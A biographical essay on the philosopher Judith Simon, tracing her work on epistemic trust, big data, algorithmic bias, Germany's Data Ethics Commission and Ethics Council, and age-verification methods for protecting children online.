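# Judith Simon: philosopher of technology and policy adviser

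## From psychology to the philosophy of trust and knowledge, 1996 to 2017

Judith Simon (born 1977) is a German philosopher who studies the ethics of digital technology and how people use it to gain knowledge. She has held the chair of Ethics in Information Technology at the University of Hamburg since 2017. According to Universität Hamburg's profile *Prof. Dr. Judith Simon*, she was vice-chair of the German Ethics Council, an independent body that advises Germany's government and parliament, until June 2026. That month she joined the European Commission's AI Act Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts on AI models that can perform many tasks. Her public arguments about deception by generative AI came late in her career, but they draw on ideas about trust that date from well before ChatGPT.

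### Studies and first posts

From 1996 to 2002, Simon studied psychology together with philosophy, English and German language and literature, and media studies in Berlin, Marburg and Waterloo (Canada). She finished with a master's degree in psychology from the Free University of Berlin, according to the German Ethics Council's profile *Prof. Dr. phil. Judith Simon*. According to the biography attached to her lecture *Notions of Knowledge and Sociality in Social Epistemology and Social Software/Knowledge Technologies* (2008), she then did freelance usability testing, which means checking whether people can work out how to use a program.

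From 2003 to 2005 she worked in a research group on bioethics and science communication at the Max Delbrück Center for Molecular Medicine in Berlin. Her work there included co-authoring articles on the future of stem cell research in Germany and on trends in pathogenomics, the study of the genomes of disease-causing organisms, which are listed in her doctoral thesis, *Knowing Together* (Simon, 2010).

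Simon turned to philosophy in Vienna, where she worked from 2005 to 2009 as a research assistant in the university's philosophy department and began a doctorate. By 2006 she was writing about wikis as a tool for scientists from different disciplines. She spent six months at Stanford University in 2008. From 2009 to 2011 she was at the Institut Jean Nicod, a research institute at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, and she completed her Vienna doctorate in 2010.

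### Why knowledge depends on trust

The thesis belongs to social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people gain knowledge from and with others. Almost nobody could produce first-hand evidence for their own date of birth, let alone for the results of a large physics experiment. But an older philosophical tradition starts from a single person who holds a true belief and has good grounds for it, which makes relying on someone else's word look like a second-rate substitute for evidence. The Austrian Science Fund (FWF), which later paid for Simon's research on the subject, published her description of this as the "central dilemma" of epistemic trust. According to the FWF summary, nearly everything people know seems to rest on the testimony of others, while philosophers still dispute whether testimony counts as knowledge at all.

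Epistemic trust means relying on another person, institution or system for knowledge that one cannot fully check. Simon builds on the philosopher John Hardwig, who argued in 1991 that scientists who do not trust their colleagues cannot have the best evidence even in their own fields. This trust depends on the colleague being both competent and honest. But judging a colleague's competence requires expertise in the colleague's work, and a researcher who checked everything a collaborator did would lose the time that the collaboration was supposed to save.

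So people use proxies for trustworthiness, and these have changed over time. Simon draws on the historian Steven Shapin's account of seventeenth-century England, where a gentleman was considered truthful because his private income made him independent of others. Modern scientists look at track records, institutions and journals. The philosopher Philip Kitcher calls authority "earned" when it comes from past performance and "unearned" when it comes from social position. Unearned authority leaves room for prejudice. Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice about who a speaker is leads a listener to believe them less than they deserve. Simon thinks people cannot do without reputation and need to sort the valid cues from the invalid ones.

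All this assumes a distinction between trust and trustworthiness, the quality of deserving trust. Seventeenth-century gentlemen were widely trusted whether or not they deserved it, while an honest servant might not have been trusted at all. Trustworthiness can also vary with the situation. The entry on social epistemology in OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, mentions a person who is reliable on the witness stand, under threat of a perjury charge, but not in private conversation about the same matter. In *Trust, Trustworthiness and Knowledge in a Digital Age*, a later and much shorter statement of the position, Simon holds that trust is valuable only when those who receive it turn out to be trustworthy, and that people's judgments of who is trustworthy are fallible and often biased.

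### *Knowing Together*

The thesis, *Knowing Together: A Social Epistemology for Socio-Technical Epistemic Systems*, started from the web of the 2000s, where large numbers of strangers were writing encyclopedias, sorting links and rating products. Simon examined five major theories in social epistemology, those of Steve Fuller, Alvin Goldman, Miriam Solomon, Martin Kusch and Helen Longino, and found none sufficient for these systems. Several left technology out. Those that included it tended to treat it as a channel for distributing existing knowledge, or as a neutral tool used by fully rational people. Neither description fits Wikipedia, where contributors produce the content together and the software shapes how they do it.

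Simon therefore proposed to study *socio-technical epistemic systems*, in which people and technology produce or sort knowledge together. She took much of the technological side from science and technology studies, a field that examines how social life and technology shape each other. Many people can work on a question indefinitely, but something has to bring the work to a close, at least temporarily, for it to yield a product. Simon's own contribution was to classify three ways of bringing it to a close.

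| Way of closing the work | What happens to the contributions | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integration | They have to fit together into one whole | A Wikipedia article; a jointly written scientific paper |
| Aggregation | A formula combines them into a result | Product ratings, recommender systems, prediction markets |
| Selection | Someone picks one and leaves the rest | InnoCentive, a site that matches problems with people who can solve them |

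The classification matters because different systems need different things to work. All of them benefit from a varied crowd, but people who are writing an article together also need shared standards, or the pieces will not fit. Systems that average people's ratings do not need such standards, but they do need statistical variety, so that the errors do not all lean the same way. One mechanism can also contain another. In scientific peer review, an editor selects papers, but may do so by averaging the referees' marks or by having the referees talk until they reach a joint judgment.

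Aggregation also concentrates trust on the formula, whereas in a collaboration trust is spread over the participants, their methods and the material they start from. Users of a ranking or recommender system usually cannot inspect the formula, and might not understand it if they could. Simon concludes that they must either trust it blindly or stop using the system, so she demands transparency.

She was also wary of using numbers in philosophy. Goldman had applied probability calculations to testimony, and Solomon had counted the factors that incline scientists toward one theory or another. Simon objected that both put subjective estimates into calculations, making the results look more scientific than the estimates were.

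In the most radical part of the thesis, Simon treats knowledge as a status that communities confer, so an individual alone can believe, see and infer, but strictly speaking cannot know. She also sides with Kusch's relativism, on which standards of knowledge hold relative to a community's goals and exemplars, though she denies that this lets anyone make a claim true by wishing. Many philosophers would reject both positions. Little of the practical analysis depends on them, because someone who thinks an individual alone can know things still has to decide whether to believe a website.

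The thesis also makes concrete proposals for science. Simon imagines a reader who finds 80 published studies comparing two ways of teaching French, 60 of which favour method A. The case for A looks strong until the reader learns of 1,000 unpublished studies that found no difference. She proposes a database for the results of every methodologically sound study, whether or not it found an effect. *A Socio‐epistemological Framework for Scientific Publishing* (2010) applied the classification of integration, aggregation and selection to publishing on the web.

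### Whether to believe a Wikipedia article

Suppose someone reads in Wikipedia that a company once settled a lawsuit over a faulty product. The reader does not know who wrote the sentence, and so cannot judge the writer's competence or honesty. Simon argues that people who trust Wikipedia instead trust a procedure in which anyone can correct an error or easily undo a bad edit, and the site keeps a public record of both.

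The more people look at a Wikipedia article, the more likely one of them is to catch a mistake. That is a decent reason to trust Wikipedia on the whole, but it only holds on average. It doesn't tell a reader whether a particular sentence is correct when they read it, because somebody may have changed it a minute ago.

Simon looked at two tools that could help. WikiScanner, which the graduate student Virgil Griffith released in 2007, traced anonymous edits to the organisations whose computers they came from. If someone on the company's own network had deleted the sentence about the lawsuit, the reader would have a reason to distrust the version without it. In Simon's terms, the tool identifies the internet addresses that do not belong to gentlemen. The other tool, WikiDashboard, showed who had edited an article, how much and when. A burst of edits might reveal a quarrel. But Simon points out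 that a user who keeps reversing other people's changes may be a vandal or someone cleaning up after one, and the pattern alone does not show which.

WikiDashboard was also hard to read. Simon suggested something simpler, a traffic light at the top of each article that software would recalculate from the editing history after every change. She saw at once that readers would then have to trust the algorithm behind the light, and that a programmer's decisions are harder to see than an encyclopedia article. Another problem is that the light would measure controversy, which is only loosely connected with error. An article that nobody reads might contain a false sentence and still show a green light for years.

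### The trust project and the 2013 award

In 2011 Simon moved to the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, where she was a research assistant until 2014. She also led a project at the University of Vienna, "Epistemic Trust in Socio-Technical Epistemic Systems", which ran from June 2011 to May 2016 with €201,537 from the Austrian Science Fund. The plan included two case studies with computer scientists, one with a group in Barcelona on trust in multi-agent systems, in which many programs interact, and one with a group in Trento on recommender systems.

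By its end, the project had expanded to include search engines and big data. The final report, published by FWF, describes epistemic responsibility as an especially useful notion, meaning what people owe one another when they claim, pass on or accept knowledge. The report also describes invitations to advise public bodies and research funders, an early sign of the policy work that later took up much of Simon's time.

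In 2013 the International Association for Computing and Philosophy gave Simon its Herbert A. Simon Award, named after the American pioneer of artificial intelligence. The award goes to early-career scholars whose original research is likely to reshape debates at the intersection of computing and philosophy, according to *The Covey Award*, a page on the association's website that covers several of its prizes.

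### Who is responsible for knowing well

Simon's fullest treatment of responsibility from these years is the chapter *Distributed Epistemic Responsibility in a Hyperconnected Era*, published in 2015 in *The Onlife Manifesto*. The book came out of a group of scholars that the European Commission's department for digital policy had brought together. In the book's *Introduction*, Floridi (2015) recalls that he chaired the group, whose twelve other members included Simon, and presented its manifesto in Brussels on 8 February 2013.

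Programmers write search engines, companies run them, advertisers pay for them, and millions of people use them to find their way around the web. When a search engine leads someone to a false belief, Simon considers both the responsibility of the individual, who has to decide when to trust and when to be on guard, and that of the people who design and govern the system, who determine how hard that decision is.

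To sort out who can owe anything, she borrows a distinction from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders. On their account, a thing is an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, acts autonomously and adapts. An agent can be *accountable* without having intentions, but *responsibility* requires them. If a driverless car causes a crash, the car may be accountable, but nobody can sensibly hold the car by itself responsible. This use of "accountable" is unusual. In ordinary speech the word implies that one can be asked to answer for something, but here it means something closer to "the agent whose action produced the result".

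Simon draws on feminist theory for almost the opposite emphasis. The physicist and philosopher Karen Barad and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman hold that agency arises in the relations between people and things, rather than belonging to each separately. This fits the search engine rather well, since its power comes partly from everyone's habit of using it. An obvious objection is that if responsibility is spread over programmers, companies, users and code, each person or company can blame the rest, and in the end nobody is responsible.

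Simon saw the danger that people would pass responsibility on to things, and she quotes Barad's view that recognising the agency of things is no excuse for doing so. Her own answer is to distinguish *being* responsible from *taking* responsibility. For example, a government minister may take responsibility by resigning over misconduct in her ministry that she knew nothing about, even though she was at most partly responsible for it. Taking responsibility is an intentional act, so for now only humans can do it. For a knower, it means being ready to answer challenges, give evidence, and change one's mind when new evidence comes in.

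Simon holds that a machine alone cannot bear responsibility, so although "the algorithm did it" can be an accurate report of what happened, a human being still has to answer for it. But her view does not identify which human being, and the worry about nobody being responsible was mostly about that. She leaves a second gap by allowing that compounds of people and technology may bear responsibility. A company is such a compound, and its employees can blame it to avoid answering for their own actions.

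Her remarks on power offer the best material for a reply. A search company can change how it ranks pages, and a user mostly cannot even find out. The company therefore seems to owe more, and Simon insists that any account of responsibility must attend to such differences. But she gives no rule for dividing the responsibility, and she describes developing a concept that could handle agents of unequal power as a long-term task.

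The duties of designers and governments are clearer. People can answer for what they claim to know only if they can get at the evidence, so Simon supports open access to research. She wants interfaces that let people see how a system profiles them, and methods for contesting what its algorithms do. She even says people need to be able to trick systems that may be tricking them. She also supports education in digital skills and funding for systems that help people reason well.

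Her test case was Responsible Research and Innovation, a European Commission policy meant to align research with society's values. Simon noticed that the word "responsibility" appeared only twice outside the title in a Commission leaflet on the policy. The guidelines seemed to her to be mainly about professional conduct, such as hiring and communication, and to neglect researchers' responsibilities as producers of knowledge. The additions she proposed are rather abstract. She asked policymakers to remember, among other things, that knowing, doing and being are connected, that people and technology depend on each other, and that relations of knowledge are relations of power.

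In *Lessening the Burden of Individualized Responsibility in the Socio-Technical World*, Simon and Shklovski (2015) argued against leaving all responsibility to the individual. They considered existing accounts of epistemic responsibility still far too individualistic for an age in which technology has changed what a careful knower can do.

### Why politicians trust numbers

In 2014 Simon became associate professor for philosophy of science and technology at the IT University of Copenhagen, a tenured post she held until 2017. Her interest was moving from the web to government. In *The dual sociality of big data practices*, an invited conference paper, she considered both data about people and the use of such data in political decisions that affect them. She developed the work on political uses with Gernot Rieder, a doctoral student in Copenhagen and a member of the Vienna trust project.

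By then many critics had described the risks of big data, including bias and loss of privacy. In *Datatrust* (2016), Rieder and Simon asked why officials wanted it so much. They answer with a short history of whom and what people have trusted. It begins with Shapin's gentlemen, whom people believed because they were independent. Modern societies moved that trust to institutions with rules and professional standards. It took surprisingly long for people to trust numbers by themselves. States had collected statistics for centuries, but for much of that time the figures carried weight because a respected administrative elite vouched for them and interpreted them.

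That changed in the first half of the twentieth century, when better machines made it possible to take people out of more of the process. War and economic crisis had also left officials facing a suspicious public, intrusive audits and rival political demands. Rieder and Simon take their key idea from the historian Theodore Porter, who argues that experts under attack give up the judgment that trusted experts can rely on and retreat to fixed rules and calculations that anyone can check. Strict quantification offers officials what the article calls "a way of making decisions without having to decide", and on this view it is a sign of weakness.

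Behind it is the ideal that the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison call mechanical objectivity, the hope that a procedure can remove everything personal from a result. Advocates of big data promise more of this objectivity. They say that big data can automate analysis as well as collection, that correlations in huge data sets reduce the need for theory and expert judgment, and that sensors and social media make more of life measurable. All this, they say, will allow governments to predict the future. Rieder and Simon try to explain why these promises, which they do not endorse, appeal to officials whom the public distrusts. Their main example is the European Commission, which they call one of the keenest quantifiers in politics and whose authority citizens and national governments keep challenging.

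The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. *Datatrust* is a six-page commentary, and Rieder and Simon do not check whether a body with more public trust than the Commission relies less on numbers. The official documents they quote also suggest a simpler motive. These describe big data as "gold" and the new oil, and discuss productivity and growth, which sounds more like industrial policy than like officials covering themselves. Both motives may well be at work. But if distrust is even part of the reason officials rely on numbers, showing them that their data are biased will not be enough to change their habits, because they will still need numbers to cover themselves.

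This is the Wikipedia reader's problem from the thesis on a larger scale. A reader who cannot judge an author trusts a procedure instead, as does a public that no longer trusts its officials, but in both cases somebody still has to watch the procedure. In a 2017 chapter on big data as a "new empiricism", Rieder and Simon called for epistemic vigilance, or alertness to the risk of being misinformed, and warned that opaque algorithms were hindering democratic demands for transparency and accountability. Rieder made *Datatrust* the first paper of his doctoral thesis. A German version, *Vertrauen in Daten* (Rieder and Simon, 2018), appeared in a Berlin volume on algorithms in state and society, by which time Simon had left Copenhagen for the chair in Hamburg.

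## The Hamburg chair and two federal advisory bodies, 2017 to 2023

Simon took up the Hamburg chair in February 2017. The chair belongs to both the informatics and philosophy departments, according to *Judith Simon*, a profile by THE NEW INSTITUTE, a research institute where she took part in a programme on the future of democracy. Gernot Rieder, her co-author on big data, also moved to Hamburg, and Pak-Hang Wong joined them there. The publications from these years in the German Ethics Council's profile deal with AI ethics guidelines, the European Commission's ideas for assigning legal duties over AI, and the obstacles to making AI trustworthy.

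### What design can do about bias

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that helped US judges and parole officers estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. They found that it overestimated the risk for black defendants and underestimated it for white ones. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that the program was about equally accurate for every ethnic group. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (Simon, Wong and Rieder, 2020) starts from this dispute, in which both sides could appeal to a reasonable idea of fairness.

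A made-up example shows how both can have a point. Suppose that 50 of 100 defendants in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. In both groups, the program flags four out of five future reoffenders, and four out of five people it flags do reoffend, so a flag means the same in each. It flags 50 people in the first group, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 in the second, 4 of them wrongly. But that means it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who would not reoffend (20%), and only 4 of the 80 in the second (5%). As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect, better programming will not make all three rates equal across the groups, so somebody has to decide which matters most.

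Value sensitive design, which dates from the 1990s, is a method for building human values into a technology from the start. Designers go back and forth between conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. In the conceptual part, they work out which values are at stake and whom the system affects, including people who never use it. Judges and parole officers use COMPAS, for example, but defendants have the most to lose. In the empirical part, researchers use interviews, surveys and observation to learn what these people care about and how they behave, which may differ from what they say. A judge might call the COMPAS score one factor among many and still follow it nearly every time. In the technical part, designers examine which values a design helps or hinders, and build one that does better.

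The article pairs this method with a classification of bias that Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published in 1996:

- *Preexisting bias* comes from society or from individual designers, mostly without anyone intending it.
- *Technical bias* comes from the limits of the tools, for instance when a program has to turn a human quality into a number.
- *Emergent bias* appears in use, because social values have changed or because the real users differ from the ones the designers had in mind.

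Simon and colleagues share other critics' concern that computer scientists working on fairness look mostly for preexisting bias, such as prejudice in the training data. A program trained on flawless data could still go wrong when used by people it was not designed for.

By 2020, AI researchers had proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness. Value sensitive design leaves the choice among them open and requires a team to examine the values first, with help from philosophers, social scientists or lawyers. Simon and her co-authors concede that this takes a lot of resources. Their article is a review and includes no trial comparing teams that used the method with teams that did not, so the case for the method rests on argument. They also accept that better tools will not remove the injustices that get into the data, and that algorithms should not make every kind of decision. They warn of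 automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without looking for evidence against it.

In a 2021 article in Internet Policy Review, Mattis Jacobs, Christian Kurtz, Simon and Tilo Böhmann discussed another problem for the method, the distribution of power. A designer may know exactly what users value and still have to accept the terms of whoever runs the platform.

### Trust in the Corona-Warn-App

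In spring 2020 the German government wanted an app to warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. The main dispute was about where the data should go. In a centralised design, a server works out who may have caught the virus, whereas in a decentralised one the phones do the matching. According to Kutschera, in *Die Corona Warn App eine Zwischenbewertung*, Google, Apple and the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, pushed hard for the decentralised design. On 28 April the government announced that Telekom and SAP would build the app, which came out on 16 June. Privacy dominated the public debate, according to *Never ever or no matter what* (2021), a study of whether 744 people in Germany intended to use the app.

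In *Trusting the Corona-Warn-App?*, Simon and Rieder (2021) use this debate as a case study and argue that trust is desirable and justified only when people place it well. This draws on Simon's earlier distinction between trust and trustworthiness. The distinction affects what a government should aim for, because an advertising campaign might persuade millions of people to install an app without making their data any safer. Keeping the data on the phones makes the app more trustworthy, even for people who never hear about the change.

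Most people could not compare the two designs themselves, so they had to decide whether to believe ministers, hackers or two of the world's largest technology companies. The *Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy*, which Simon edited, appeared in the same month as the app, according to Internet Policy Review's *Judith Simon*.

### Two appointments in 2018

The German Ethics Council operates under a law that came into force in August 2007. Its 26 members come from fields such as science, medicine, theology, philosophy and law. They study how research and development may affect individuals and society, particularly in the life sciences, according to *German Ethics Council*, a page from DRZE, a German reference centre for bioethics.

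The federal government proposed Simon for the German Ethics Council, and Wolfgang Schäuble, then president of the Bundestag (Germany's parliament), appointed her from 1 July 2018 (German Ethics Council, 2018). She replaced Gabriele Meyer, who had left at her own request at the end of June.

The government set up the Data Ethics Commission as a temporary body on 18 July 2018 and gave it a year to produce ethical guidelines and specific recommendations on algorithmic decisions, AI and data. Simon was one of its 16 members. According to Universität Hamburg, the first meeting was on 5 September.

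Marit Hansen, another member and Schleswig-Holstein's data protection commissioner, described the work in an article in FIfF-Kommunikation's *Wer verantwortet Künstliche Intelligenz?* (2020). The members met for at least two days a month and received no fee. There were more lawyers than members from any other discipline, and despite the Commission's name only a few members were thoroughly trained in ethics. Three seats belonged to institutions: the federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), the Federation of German Industries and the federal data protection commissioner.

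### Grading algorithms by the harm they could do

The Commission presented its report on 23 October 2019. It has 240 pages and 75 recommendations, according to Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2019). Roughly half concern data and the rest algorithmic systems. The Commission chose the term "algorithmic systems" over "AI" because it considered AI only one variety of such systems and thought the others raise many of the same ethical questions.

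The Data Ethics Commission's best-known proposal was to match the rules for a system to its *criticality*, or potential for harm. According to the commission's executive summary, criticality combines how likely harm is with how severe it would be. Severity depends on factors such as which rights are at stake and how many people the system affects. Likelihood depends partly on how much of the decision the software makes and whether anyone can reverse it. Both may also depend on who runs the system, such as the state or a company with market power.

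| Level | Potential for harm | What the Commission proposed | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None or negligible | No special measures | A drinks machine; a spam filter under the user's control |
| 2 | Some | Measures such as a published risk assessment, transparency duties or later inspections | Dynamic pricing |
| 3 | Regular or significant | In addition, measures such as approval before use | Personalised pricing |
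| 4 | Serious | In addition, measures such as a live interface for constant oversight | Pricing by a company with market power |
| 5 | Untenable | A complete or partial ban | Autonomous weapons |

In *Die KI-Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission aus Sicht der Datenschutzaufsicht*, Hansen (2021) used pricing to illustrate the three middle levels. An online shop might raise the price of umbrellas whenever it rains. The potential for harm grows if the shop sets a separate price for each customer, and grows again if customers cannot buy elsewhere.

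Operators would have to label a system at any level if people might mistake it for a human being in a way that raises ethical problems.

The Commission wanted the EU to turn the scheme into a regulation for all algorithmic systems. The consumer federation vzbv (2019) urged European lawmakers to do so, and its *Evaluierung* (2021) assessed how far Germany and the EU had carried out the recommendations. AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, expected the ideas to reach the EU, pointing out that Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the European Commission, was German and had promised rules for AI (Fortune, 2019).

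The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, matches duties to risk. It bans some practices, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems and places few or no requirements on most others. It also requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. But it covers only AI, not algorithms in general, it identifies high-risk systems mainly through lists of products and uses, and it has no live interface for regulators. It also exempts military systems, so it doesn't cover Hansen's example for level 5. It is hard to tell how much the EU took from the German report, because lawmakers had long regulated medicines and machinery by risk, and many other groups were advising the EU.

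Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, objected to the Data Ethics Commission's final report. Bitkom's response, *Stellungnahme Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2020), predicted overregulation and bureaucracy that could undermine the government's own plans to promote AI. The association also complained that attributing a potential for harm even to the algorithm in a drinks machine would not build trust in digital technology.

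The drinks machine is a weak example, because it belongs on level 1, where no special rules apply. According to slides on the Commission's position by IRDT (2021), an institute for digital law in Trier, most algorithmic systems need no regulation. Bitkom's objection about paperwork is stronger, because somebody still has to establish that a product belongs on level 1 and not on level 2.

AlgorithmWatch welcomed some of the ideas but found parts of the report "blurry". It noted that thousands of systems were already in use and that several might fall between the levels. Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German expert network where Simon has been in a working group since 2018, stressed that the same system can be harmless in one setting and highly critical in another. The Commission had anticipated this and wanted assessors to consider the whole socio-technical system, including the people involved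 and where it is used. This answers the objection but makes grading harder, because a regulator cannot grade a program once and rely on the result everywhere.

Hansen recalled that some data protection officials had worried beforehand about an approach based on ethics. The Commission answered that regulation is necessary and that ethical principles cannot replace it. Ulrich Kelber, then the federal data protection commissioner, had helped write the Commission's report and praised it in BfDI's *Report of the Data Ethics Commission strengthens Data Protection* (2019).

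All members approved the report, with no recorded dissent. According to Hansen, they revised the wording until everyone found it acceptable enough. This allowed industry and consumer representatives to support the same text, which is unusual, but it may also explain some of the blurriness.

### *Humans and Machines*

In October 2020 Schäuble asked the Ethics Council to examine the ethics of relations between humans and machines. The Council published its opinion, *Humans and Machines – Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, on 20 March 2023, about four months after the release of ChatGPT. According to a press release from the German Ethics Council (2023), Simon chaired the working group and Julian Nida-Rümelin was its vice-chair. At the press conference, Alena Buyx, who chaired the Council, used the German word *Sprecher* or *Sprecherin* for both of them (transcript in Buyx 2023, *Pressekonferenz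 anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“*), which probably explains why other accounts call Simon the group's spokesperson or co-chair.

In the summary of *Humans and Machines* (2023), the German Ethics Council says that machines neither reason nor act. It distinguishes theoretical reason, which people use to reach sound beliefs, from practical reason, which they use to act responsibly and lead a coherent life. Practical reason requires empathy, impulse control and the ability to weigh conflicting values, among other things. In humans, all of this depends on having a body and living in a society. Action in the strict sense requires an intention, and the Council holds that machines have none. Since only those who can act can be responsible, responsibility stays with the people behind the machine.

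Functionalists disagree, because they think a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, so a computer could have one just as a brain can. The Council replies that behaviour alone does not show whether there is any experience behind it. It also cites John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone answers questions in Chinese by following instructions, without knowing the language. On this view, even a perfect simulation of human thinking would not be enough for a mental state, so better performance by AI would not refute the Council.

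The argument about bodies is unlikely to persuade a functionalist, who could reply that it explains how humans come to have reason, and that something else might come to have it in another way. The Council called it "questionable" whether complex machines could ever take part in this kind of reasoning, but Buyx told journalists that the short answer was no.

Simon had allowed in 2015 that a driverless car could be an agent, but in the opinion the Council prefers to reserve the word "action" for humans.

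Most of the practical advice rests on whether handing a task to a machine expands or diminishes people's capacity to act and take responsibility, which the Council calls human authorship. Functionalists could accept this test too. Simon introduced it at the press conference, where she said that delegation should in principle expand people's ability to act, and that a gain for some people can be a loss for others. She also said that ethical judgments about AI often depend on the details of the technology, its setting and the institutions around it.

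In medicine, software that detects tumours earlier gives doctors and patients more options. If careful studies have shown that an AI application works better than conventional treatment, the Council wants all relevant patients to have access to it. But doctors who leave a task to software may lose the skill and check the software's results less carefully. The Council rejects completely replacing doctors, even where staff are short, because patients in complex situations need to deal with a person.

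The Council took a similar view of schools, where it was less worried about a program for one narrow task than about one that takes over most of a teacher's role. It thought that current technology did not justify using software that monitors pupils' attention through cameras or microphones. Some members were open to future versions if research showed that pupils learned better and the effect on privacy was acceptable, while others wanted a ban.

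Social media algorithms save people time by choosing what they see, but also take over some of people's judgments about what is relevant. The Council admitted that the evidence on filter bubbles and political manipulation was unclear and partly contradictory. It still recommended giving independent researchers access to platform data, offering feeds without personalisation, and considering a public European alternative to the commercial platforms.

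Simon presented the part on public administration herself. She said that nobody had shown that decision software necessarily improves decisions, and that it can entrench existing injustices while looking neutral. One of the Council's examples is an Austrian system that predicts unemployed people's chances of finding work. A busy official can easily come to follow such predictions every time. The Council therefore suggested examining whether officials should have to justify following the software rather than, as is usual, departing from it.

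Simon also asked what role predictions should play in decisions about other people. Even if software calculates a 99% probability that someone will offend, she said, nobody can know whether that person belongs to the other 1%. The same is true of an experienced judge's prediction. Her remark supports human review only if the reviewer can learn something about the person that the software has missed. The Council does insist on examining individual cases.

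The Council also returned to the problem behind the COMPAS dispute, that a system cannot always satisfy different ideas of fairness at once. It held that developers should not choose between these ideas and that society needs democratic procedures for doing so. This position is more definite than the 2020 article's, though the Council did not design the procedures. It was firmer that any technical process should end with a person who has the power to decide and the duty to take responsibility for the decision.

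Early coverage focused on the warnings. The Star's *German Ethics Council* (2023) opened with a call for strict limits on AI, but also noted the Council's support for AI in medicine. Countercurrents' *Germany’s Ethics Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treated as a key idea that AI must not replace humans. Armin Grunwald, a member of the Council, defended the opinion in Euro Security's *We insist that people continue to have the last word* (2023). Buyx had also said that AI must not replace humans, but this describes the recommendations poorly, because the Council accepts that machines may take over narrow tasks when this enables people to do more.

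## Vice-chair of the Ethics Council and European adviser, 2024 to 2026

Simon became one of the German Ethics Council's three vice-chairs when its new membership began work on 14 November 2024, with the legal scholar Helmut Frister as chair. In the council's *Der Deutsche Ethikrat stellt sich vor*, where each member wrote a few lines, she wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs had made the social importance of AI much easier to see. She also wrote that technologies that reach into almost every part of life should be good ethically as well as technically.

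Simon left the Council in June 2026, almost certainly because the law limits members to two four-year terms. She had joined on 1 July 2018, so her second full term ended on 30 June 2026.

In her last months there, she was advising three bodies at once on how to protect children online.

### Three bodies on one subject

In October 2025 Julia Klöckner, the president of the Bundestag, referred the protection of children online to the Ethics Council. The Council set up a working group in November, according to Simon's slides in *Kinder- und Jugendschutz in der digitalen Welt*, and she co-chaired the work on the resulting opinion. Karin Prien, the federal minister for education and family affairs, had already set up an expert commission in September and asked it for a strategy and specific recommendations. Simon was also a member of that commission, according to her research group's news page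 at the University of Hamburg. She also served on the Special Panel on child safety online, which the European Commission created in March 2026 to advise its president, Ursula von der Leyen, including on possible age limits for social media and other services.

Much of the public debate was about age limits for social media. Australia had barred under-16s from holding accounts since 10 December 2025. In Germany, the governing CDU and SPD called for a limit of 14 in February 2026, and the Greens did the same in April.

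### How to check somebody's age

To keep out 12-year-olds, a website usually has to check every visitor's age. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, a preprint dated 26 March 2026, compares four ways of doing this. Simon wrote it with Lueks, Dreyer and Hannes Federrath, a Hamburg colleague.

| Method | How it works | Reliability | Main costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age verification | The user shows an official document, or a bank or authority that knows the user confirms the age | High | Exposes identity data; shuts out people without documents |
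| Age estimation | Software guesses the age from a face or voice | Low to medium | Uses biometric data; may be less accurate for some groups |
| Age inference | A platform guesses the age from what the user does online | Low to medium | Requires constant tracking |
| Parental control and consent | Parents set limits on the child's device or approve requests | High, if parents switch it on | Leaves other children unprotected; can cut off teenagers who need help without their parents knowing |

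Documents give the most reliable answer, but many people lack them. In Germany, identity documents become compulsory only at 16. In the United States, an estimated 60% of 15- to 19-year-olds and 11% of adults have no driving licence or similar photo ID.

Face scans can estimate age without a document, but they are inaccurate for teenagers. When the US standards institute NIST tested such software in 2024, even the best programs misjudged teenagers' ages by three to five years on average. Every program placed fewer than 35% of 13-year-olds within a year of their true age.

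Age inference takes no effort from the user, and it might detect when a child takes over an adult's account. But in an Australian survey only about 16% of adults felt comfortable with it, compared with 38% for a face or voice scan. The preprint is inconsistent about the survey's results on identity cards, reporting in one passage that two-thirds of adults are comfortable showing one and in another that people prefer the face scan.

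Privacy also depends on where the check takes place. If a bank confirms a customer's age when the customer opens a gambling site, the bank learns about the gambling. A phone can instead do the check itself and from then on send only the message "old enough", but the site has to trust the phone's result.

A digital wallet avoids this weakness. An authority or company checks the user's age once and issues a credential, which the phone uses to prove to a site that its owner is over 18. With the right cryptography, the proof reveals no name or birth date, the issuer cannot see where people use it, and sites cannot use it to recognise a returning visitor. Some simpler schemes issue single-use vouchers with serial numbers, which hide the birth date but still let the issuer trace where people used them. Lueks and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to require specific cryptographic properties. They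 argue that a general duty of "privacy by design" allows invasive systems to comply on paper.

Teenagers can get round all of these methods by using a VPN, which makes a device appear to be in another country, or by asking an adult to pass the check for them. Since strict checks are about as easy to avoid as mild ones, Lueks and colleagues prefer slightly less reliable methods that do much less damage. They rank parental controls first, checks on the device second and privacy-preserving wallets third. Where criminal law forbids giving minors access, as with pornography, they consider a wallet the minimum.

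This reasoning works well for a 16-year-old who can set up a VPN, but it is weaker for a nine-year-old, who probably can't, so a stricter check might make a real difference. The evidence for parental controls is also mixed. A survey cited in the preprint found that only about 47% of parents fully use the controls on their children's phones. An internal Meta survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents found that supervision tools inside apps did little against compulsive use, but it was about habits and does not show whether a phone can keep a child away from pornography.

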